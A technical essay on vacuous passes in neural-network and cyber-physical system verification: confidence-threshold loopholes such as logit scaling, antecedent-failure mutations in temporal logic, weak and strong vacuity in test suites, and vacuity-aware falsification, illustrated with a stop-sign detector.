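TwoSafe also replaces softmax with a simpler test. If the confidence exceeds κ, the winning logit must be at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)) above every other logit, for any number of classes. The table gives the lowest threshold at which the tool proved each version within two hours, and whether the authors found a witness. LHC classifies particles at CERN, ACAS Xu is the aircraft benchmark, and HAR uses sensors on the body to recognize activities such as walking.

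| Network | Inputs | ε | Original version | Symmetric version | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | yes |
| LHC | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 | yes |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 | no |
| HAR | 561 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 | yes |

Athavale and colleagues get the witnesses from what they call a lightweight check. TwoSafe computes the network's output at the center of each piece of the region it examines, and some of these outputs exceed the threshold, although the tool doesn't search for confident inputs. The paper reports this for each benchmark but not for each threshold, and a witness at 0.6 would not show that the network's confidence exceeds 0.99 on any input.

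For ACAS Xu, they found no witness and say that the guarantee may be vacuous. One likely reason is that these networks learned to reproduce a numerical score for each piece of advice, not probabilities, so training did not push the softmax of those scores toward 1. A confidence above 0.6 needs a gap of at least ln(1.5), about 0.41, between the best score and each of the others. If a verifier proved that no input in the region has such a gap, all the ACAS Xu proofs would be vacuous.

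The running times don't establish whether a high threshold leaves anything to prove. TwoSafe proved the original version for ACAS Xu in 6,742 seconds at κ = 0.7 and in 182 seconds at 0.99. The paper's explanation, that a higher threshold leaves a smaller part of the region to prove, is a good one, but the proof would also get faster if nothing were left.

### Passing by never being confident

A developer can make a network satisfy a property with a fixed confidence threshold κ without making the network more robust. Dividing all the logits by ten lowers every confidence without changing any classification. If a two-class network's highest confidence was 0.999, it falls to about 0.67, so no input reaches κ = 0.7 and the property holds vacuously.

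Dividing the logits also makes the smallest passing threshold look better. The gradual network's threshold falls from about 0.6 to about 0.51, although the network still changes class in exactly the same places. Comparing two networks by their smallest passing thresholds is therefore misleading unless their confidences mean the same thing.

This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. A network trained on data that doesn't determine the answer should have low confidence, so it will pass more easily than a network trained on better data.

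Chen and colleagues train for a stricter property that has no confidence condition. It requires that no change to the low-cost features lower any sample's score by more than about 3.9, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.98. The loophole remains, because a classifier whose scores all lie between −1.9 and 1.9 satisfies this property automatically. None of its scores can fall by more than 3.8, and its confidence never exceeds 0.87.

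They also report detection rates next to the verified properties. For a classifier of Twitter spam accounts that satisfies five properties at once, the true positive rate was 5.4% lower than for an unconstrained model, and the false positive rate was 0.1% higher. These rates are useful for detecting a classifier that gives every sample the same class, but not one that is never confident, because they depend only on whether each score is above or below zero.

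Calibration error, which Athavale and colleagues refer to, detects some vacuous passes. It compares confidence with accuracy, so a network that is right 95% of the time with a confidence of 0.55 has an error of 0.40. But a network that is right 55% of the time with the same confidence has a calibration error of 0, and it still passes vacuously at every threshold of 0.55 or higher.

Even perfect calibration would reveal little about how many applicants exceed the German Credit network's confidence threshold. The network is right 71% of the time, so if it were perfectly calibrated, its average confidence would be 0.71. Its smallest passing threshold is 0.75, and with that average, anywhere from none to 84% of applicants could be above it.

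The share of held-out records whose confidence exceeds κ, measured separately for each class, would show whether a guarantee is empty or nearly empty. Measuring it takes one run of the network per record. If the share is zero, the highest confidence in the region shows whether any other input there exceeds κ. The network's accuracy on the records above κ also matters, because its predictions can be confident and robust but still wrong.

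The danger of a vacuous pass depends on what the system does with answers whose confidence is below κ. If it sends them to a person, as Athavale and colleagues suggest, a network that is never confident will send every case, and the staff will soon notice. If the system acts on every answer regardless of confidence, the proof covers none of that network's decisions.

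## Test runs in which the detector stays silent

A moving car needs requirements that extend over time, such as "whenever the detector fires, the car slows within two seconds". To check such a requirement, an engineer records the detector's score and the car's speed throughout a real or simulated drive. If the detector never fires during the drive, the drive satisfies the requirement however the car behaves.

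Finding an image that makes the detector fire doesn't show that the detector can fire during a drive, because the controller influences which images the camera takes. Suppose a car's map marks a stopping point 12 meters before each stop sign, and the car halves its remaining distance to that point every second. If the car starts 60 meters from the sign, it is 36 meters away after one second, then 24, 18 and 15, and it never reaches 12. Suppose also that the detector fires only when a sign is closer than 10 meters. A photograph taken at 5 meters makes the detector fire, so the antecedent query over images succeeds. But the car never gets close enough to take that photograph, so the requirement passes vacuously on every such drive. If the engineer added the detector for signs missing from the map, none of these drives tests it.

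Over time, the antecedent query therefore becomes a question of whether the running system can reach a state in which the detector fires. Updating the controller can change the answer, even if the detector and the region stay the same. An engineer can prove that the detector never fires by finding a set of states that includes every starting state, that the system never leaves, and on which the detector is silent. In the example, the states more than 12 meters from the sign form such a set, since half of a positive distance is still positive.

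In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) study systems in which software controls a physical process, such as cars and medical devices. They point out that verification is undecidable for the standard mathematical model of such systems, so no algorithm can settle every case. Engineers mostly test these systems instead, and need to find out which tests give any evidence about whether the system meets the requirement.

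### When a condition counts

Dokhanchi and colleagues write requirements in a logic that adds time limits to "always" and "eventually". G[0,28] means "at every moment from second 0 to second 28", and F[0,2] means "at some moment within the next two seconds". For a run of 30 seconds, the stop-sign requirement becomes:

G[0,28](fires ⇒ F[0,2] slows).

It stops at second 28 so that the car always has its full two seconds to react before the recording ends.

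To find silent runs, they build a second formula, the antecedent-failure mutation, which is true when the condition is false at every moment when it could matter. For the stop-sign requirement, this formula is G[0,28](not fires). They call a run that satisfies the mutation a vacuous signal and do not consider it a useful test.

The effective interval of a part of the requirement is the period in which that part can influence the result. To compute it, a tool starts with the interval from 0 to 0 for the whole formula and works inward. Each G or F adds its start time to the start of the interval and its end time to the end, while "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" change nothing. The detector's effective interval is 0 to 28 seconds, so a run in which it first fires at second 29 is still vacuous.

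Effective intervals are harder to see when one condition sits inside another, as in an example from the paper:

G[1,2]( F[3,5] b ⇒ G[4,6]( c ⇒ F[0,2] d ) ).

At every moment t from second 1 to second 2, the formula looks three to five seconds ahead for b. If b occurs there, then every c that occurs four to six seconds after t must be followed by d within two seconds. The formula has two antecedents:

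- "F[3,5] b" lies inside G[1,2] only, so its effective interval is 1 to 2. Its mutation says that b never occurs between seconds 4 and 7.
- "c" lies inside G[1,2] and G[4,6], so its effective interval is 1 + 4 to 2 + 6, or 5 to 8. Its mutation says that c never occurs between seconds 5 and 8.

A run in which c occurs only at second 4 is therefore vacuous in c, although a simple search of the log would find a c.

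Checking each antecedent separately can miss a vacuous run. Suppose b occurs only at second 7 and c only at second 5. Both events fall within the times that matter, so neither mutation holds and the method reports nothing. But b at second 7 satisfies the outer condition only for t = 2, and for that t, the inner condition requires c between seconds 6 and 8. The c at second 5 is too early, so the run passes whether or not d happens. An engineer with nested conditions should therefore also replace d with false and check the run again. In this example the run would still pass, which shows that it is vacuous.

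### Replacing parts of a requirement on one run

A pass of the stop-sign property can depend on both networks over a run, but not on a single image, where either the detector's silence or the controller's output is enough. Suppose the detector fires once, at second 5, and the car slows once, at second 6. Replacing "slows" with false turns the requirement into "the detector never fires", which is untrue of this run. Replacing "fires" with true turns it into "the car slows within two seconds of every moment", which is also untrue.

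The run just described is a counterexample to a theorem by Dokhanchi and colleagues. The theorem is that if a requirement contains an "or" (an implication counts as one), every run that satisfies it also satisfies some version in which one basic part is false. In their proof, they pick a single moment and drop whichever half of the "or" is unnecessary there, but in this run, one half is necessary at second 5 and the other at second 10. The mistake doesn't affect their method for finding vacuous signals. The counterexample also shows that a single drive can give evidence about the detector and the car's response together.

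### How many test runs met the condition

The paper's experiments use a simulated automatic transmission and S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches for inputs that make a simulation violate a requirement. Each run lasts 30 seconds. For four requirements, the researchers counted the runs in which the condition never held.

| Requirement | Vacuous runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| After a shift from second gear to first, the car doesn't return to second within 2.5 seconds | 1,989 of 2,000 | 11 |
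| After a shift into first gear, the car stays there for 2.5 seconds | 1,994 of 2,000 | 6 |
| If the engine speed stays at or below 4,500 for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays at or below 85 for the first 10 | 97 of 307 | 210 |
| Within 10 seconds the car's speed exceeds 80, and from then on the engine speed stays below 4,500 | 1,996 of 2,000 | 4 |

Suppose all 2,000 runs satisfied the requirement about returning to second gear. Only 11 of them included the gear change. If the runs were independent random tests, 2,000 passes would put the overall failure rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, but 11 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 24% among drives that include the gear change. Even the 24% figure is optimistic, because S-TaLiRo uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, so the runs aren't independent.

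The fourth requirement has a different problem. In English it joins its two parts with "and", but the paper's formula uses an implication:

F[0,10](speed ≥ 80 ⇒ G[0,30] engine speed ≤ 4,500).

In 1,996 runs the car's speed never reached 80 in the first 10 seconds. All of these runs violate the English sentence but satisfy the formula.

The other four runs probably pass for an equally poor reason. Because the implication is inside "eventually", it needs to hold at only one moment, and it holds whenever the speed is below 80. If the car starts from rest, the implication holds at second 0 in every run, so no run can violate the requirement. The antecedent-failure mutation misses this because it checks whether the condition is false throughout the interval, but the requirement passes if the condition is false at any one moment. A stop-sign requirement with the same mistake, "at some point in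 the drive, if the detector fires, the car slows", would pass as soon as the detector stayed silent for one frame.

### Mistakes in the requirements themselves

This confusion of "and" with "if … then" seems to be common. In an online survey, Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalize a requirement about a car's speed v: it must rise above 100 at some moment in the first 30 seconds, then remain there for 20 seconds. One answer was:

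F[0,30](v > 100 ⇒ G[0,20] v > 100).

This formula is true of every drive. If the speed is at or below 100 at some moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication holds at that moment. Otherwise the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, so it stays there for the first 20.

The same formula turned up in a separate study of a graphical tool for writing requirements. The participants were twenty people from Arizona State University with little or no experience of requirements and ten from industry who had worked with them. Each received ten sentences about a car to formalize. The researchers then ran 87 of the resulting specifications through three automatic checks, removing the faulty ones at each stage:

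- 5 of the 87 were true of every run or of none.
- 9 of the remaining 82 contained a redundant part, which the rest of the specification already implied.
- 5 of the remaining 73 were vacuous in every system, because some part could never affect the result.

Altogether, 19 of the 87 specifications, or 22%, had a fault that a program could find without a car or a simulator. The true error rate may well be higher, since these checks don't compare the formula with the English sentence. They can also be slow, taking about 11 hours for one specification.

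The stop-sign requirement would pass all three checks because the formula is fine, and only the runs can show that the detector is silent. Checking the runs takes much less computation, and the amount is proportional to the length of the recording, the size of the formula and the number of implications. An engineer who already stores the detector's score can check old test runs without repeating them.

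### A silent run and a silent test suite

One silent run is only one uninformative test, but if every run in a test suite is silent, the engineer has learned nothing about how the car responds to the detector. She also has to find out whether the detector could fire on any other run. In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman distinguish two kinds of vacuous pass. A pass is weakly vacuous if some part of the requirement made no difference on any run in the suite. It is strongly vacuous if that part makes no difference on any run the system can produce, which is the kind of vacuity model checkers look for.

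Weak vacuity can mean that the suite needs more tests, for example because the simulated streets have no stop signs. It can also be the first sign of strong vacuity, as with the car that always stops 12 meters away. Adding tests can show which explanation is right only if one of them makes the detector fire. Ball and Kupferman show that, for the untimed requirements they study, checking one occurrence of a part of the formula at a time finds weak vacuity in time polynomial in the size of the tests and the formula.

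They also show how to learn more from a test suite than the number of silent runs. A requirement can be written as a monitor, a small state machine that runs alongside the system and gets stuck when a violation occurs. For the stop-sign requirement, the monitor would wait until the detector fires, then count down two seconds unless the car slows. If the monitor has only one possible move at each step, the tester marks each transition as the tests use it. Any transition left unmarked made no difference to the result.

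In their example, a circuit must acknowledge each request at once or within the next two steps. Three test sequences pass and together exercise every transition of the circuit, so an ordinary coverage report would show full coverage. But the tests never trigger the monitor's transition for an acknowledgement that arrives two steps after a request, with no new request at the same time. A tester who tries to trigger it finds that she can't, because the circuit acknowledges a request only when it can answer at once or when another request arrives. It therefore never acknowledges a request that gets no immediate answer and isn't followed by another.

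A car could have the same fault if it brakes only when the detector fires on two separate occasions. In simulations with clear signs, the detector usually fires repeatedly, so every test passes and no run is silent. But the car fails to brake when a truck hides the sign after a single detection. The unmarked transition in the monitor, "the car slows although the detector has not fired again", would prompt the engineer to create that drive.

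### Making the detector fire before looking for a violation

A search tool can also try to avoid silent runs. Fainekos (2017), in *Specification guided testing and verification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains the usual method, which measures how far a run is from violating the requirement. This distance, called robustness, is negative if the run violates the requirement. The tool changes the inputs to minimize the robustness.

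The robustness of an implication at any moment is the larger of two margins, the amount by which the antecedent is false and the amount by which the consequent is true. Suppose the detector's score is −0.4 and the car slows by 3 km/h more than it must. The larger margin is 3, so the search is directed at making the car slow less and has no information about the detector. If the car instead falls short by 2 km/h, the consequent's margin is −2, the larger margin is 0.4, and the search starts to raise the detector's score. Whether the search is directed at the detector therefore depends partly on the units of the two measurements.

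Vacuity-aware falsification separates the two goals. Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017), in *Vacuity aware falsification for MTL request-response specifications*, proposed it for requirements of the form "if this happens, that must follow". The same team describes a test of the method in *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report* (Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2017):

1. Search for inputs that make the condition true, in this test during the first half of the run.
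2. Then search for a violation of the full requirement.

The test used Toyota's model of an engine fuel controller. When the throttle angle jumps from below 8.8 degrees to above 40, or falls back, the error in the air-fuel ratio must stay within a small limit from one to five seconds afterward. Each search method had 50 attempts, with 100 simulated runs per attempt.

| Method | Attempts that found a violation, ordinary search | Attempts that found a violation, condition first |
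|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Simulated annealing | 9 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Simulated annealing repeatedly makes small changes to the inputs and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. It found violations about three times as often when it met the condition first. The difference for random sampling could easily be due to chance.

It isn't clear why the method helped simulated annealing so much. In a further experiment, every input contained a throttle jump by design, so the condition was always true, yet simulated annealing succeeded in only 4 of 50 attempts. The team concludes that the hard part of this benchmark is violating the consequent. That seems right, though each of these inputs contained just one short pulse, which left fewer chances for a violation than several jumps would. The detector must fire for a test to be useful, but making it fire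 may be easier than violating the consequent.

The throttle requirement was still in use nine years later. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes how one competing tool, ATheNA, approaches it. Engineers can give ATheNA a handwritten search goal, which gets 80% of the weight for this requirement. This goal pushes the throttle above 40 degrees on both sides of its lowest setting and then lowers that setting, which produces the required jumps.

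Nobody can write such a goal for a neural detector, because nobody knows in advance which images make it fire. The 2026 benchmarks don't raise this difficulty, because their neural networks control a levitating magnet and a steam condenser, and no requirement has a neural detector as its condition. For a stop-sign detector, the engineer could use the raw score as the goal of the first search. The yes-or-no answer would work less well, because it doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. She would also have to limit the search to realistic scenes, or it may find a pattern of shadows that makes the detector fire.

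### Counting the drives that matter

The simplest way to meet the condition is to put stop signs in the simulated scenes, but the detector may miss them. In the constructed log below, all 1,000 simulated 30-second drives satisfy the stop-sign requirement.

| | Drives | Detector fires by second 28 | Detector is silent until second 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign placed in the scene | 200 | 120 | 80 |
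| No sign in the scene | 800 | 15 | 785 |

The detector is silent in 865 drives, so at most 135 of the 1,000 passes depend on how the car responds to a detection. The 785 silent drives without a sign passed vacuously, as they should. In the 15 drives where the detector fired without a sign, the car slowed for something else, perhaps a red awning. These passes aren't vacuous, but she learns nothing about stop signs from them.

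The 80 silent drives with a sign need a closer look. The simulator has a record of where the sign was at every moment, so the engineer can sort them automatically:

- In 45, the car turned off or the run ended before the sign came into view.
- In 5, the sign came into view only after second 28, outside the detector's effective interval.
- In 30, the sign was in plain view and the detector missed it.

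She should also check *when* the detector fired in the other 120 drives. If it fired on another object early in 8 of them and then missed the sign, a count of drives would include those 8 as successes.

This leaves 112 drives in which the detector fired on a sign in time, out of 150 in which it could have, or about 75%. Dividing 120 by 200 would have given 60%, which mixes the detector's mistakes with signs that were never visible. The engineer has to change the route or the position of the sign to fix the 45 drives without a view of it, but needs a better detector to fix the 38 misses.

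If the car drove past the sign without slowing in 20 of those 38 drives, all 1,000 drives would still satisfy the requirement. In a simulation, the engineer can avoid this by taking the condition from the simulator's record: "whenever a stop sign is in view within 30 meters, the car slows within two seconds". Each of those 20 drives then counts as a violation, provided the car came that close to the sign.
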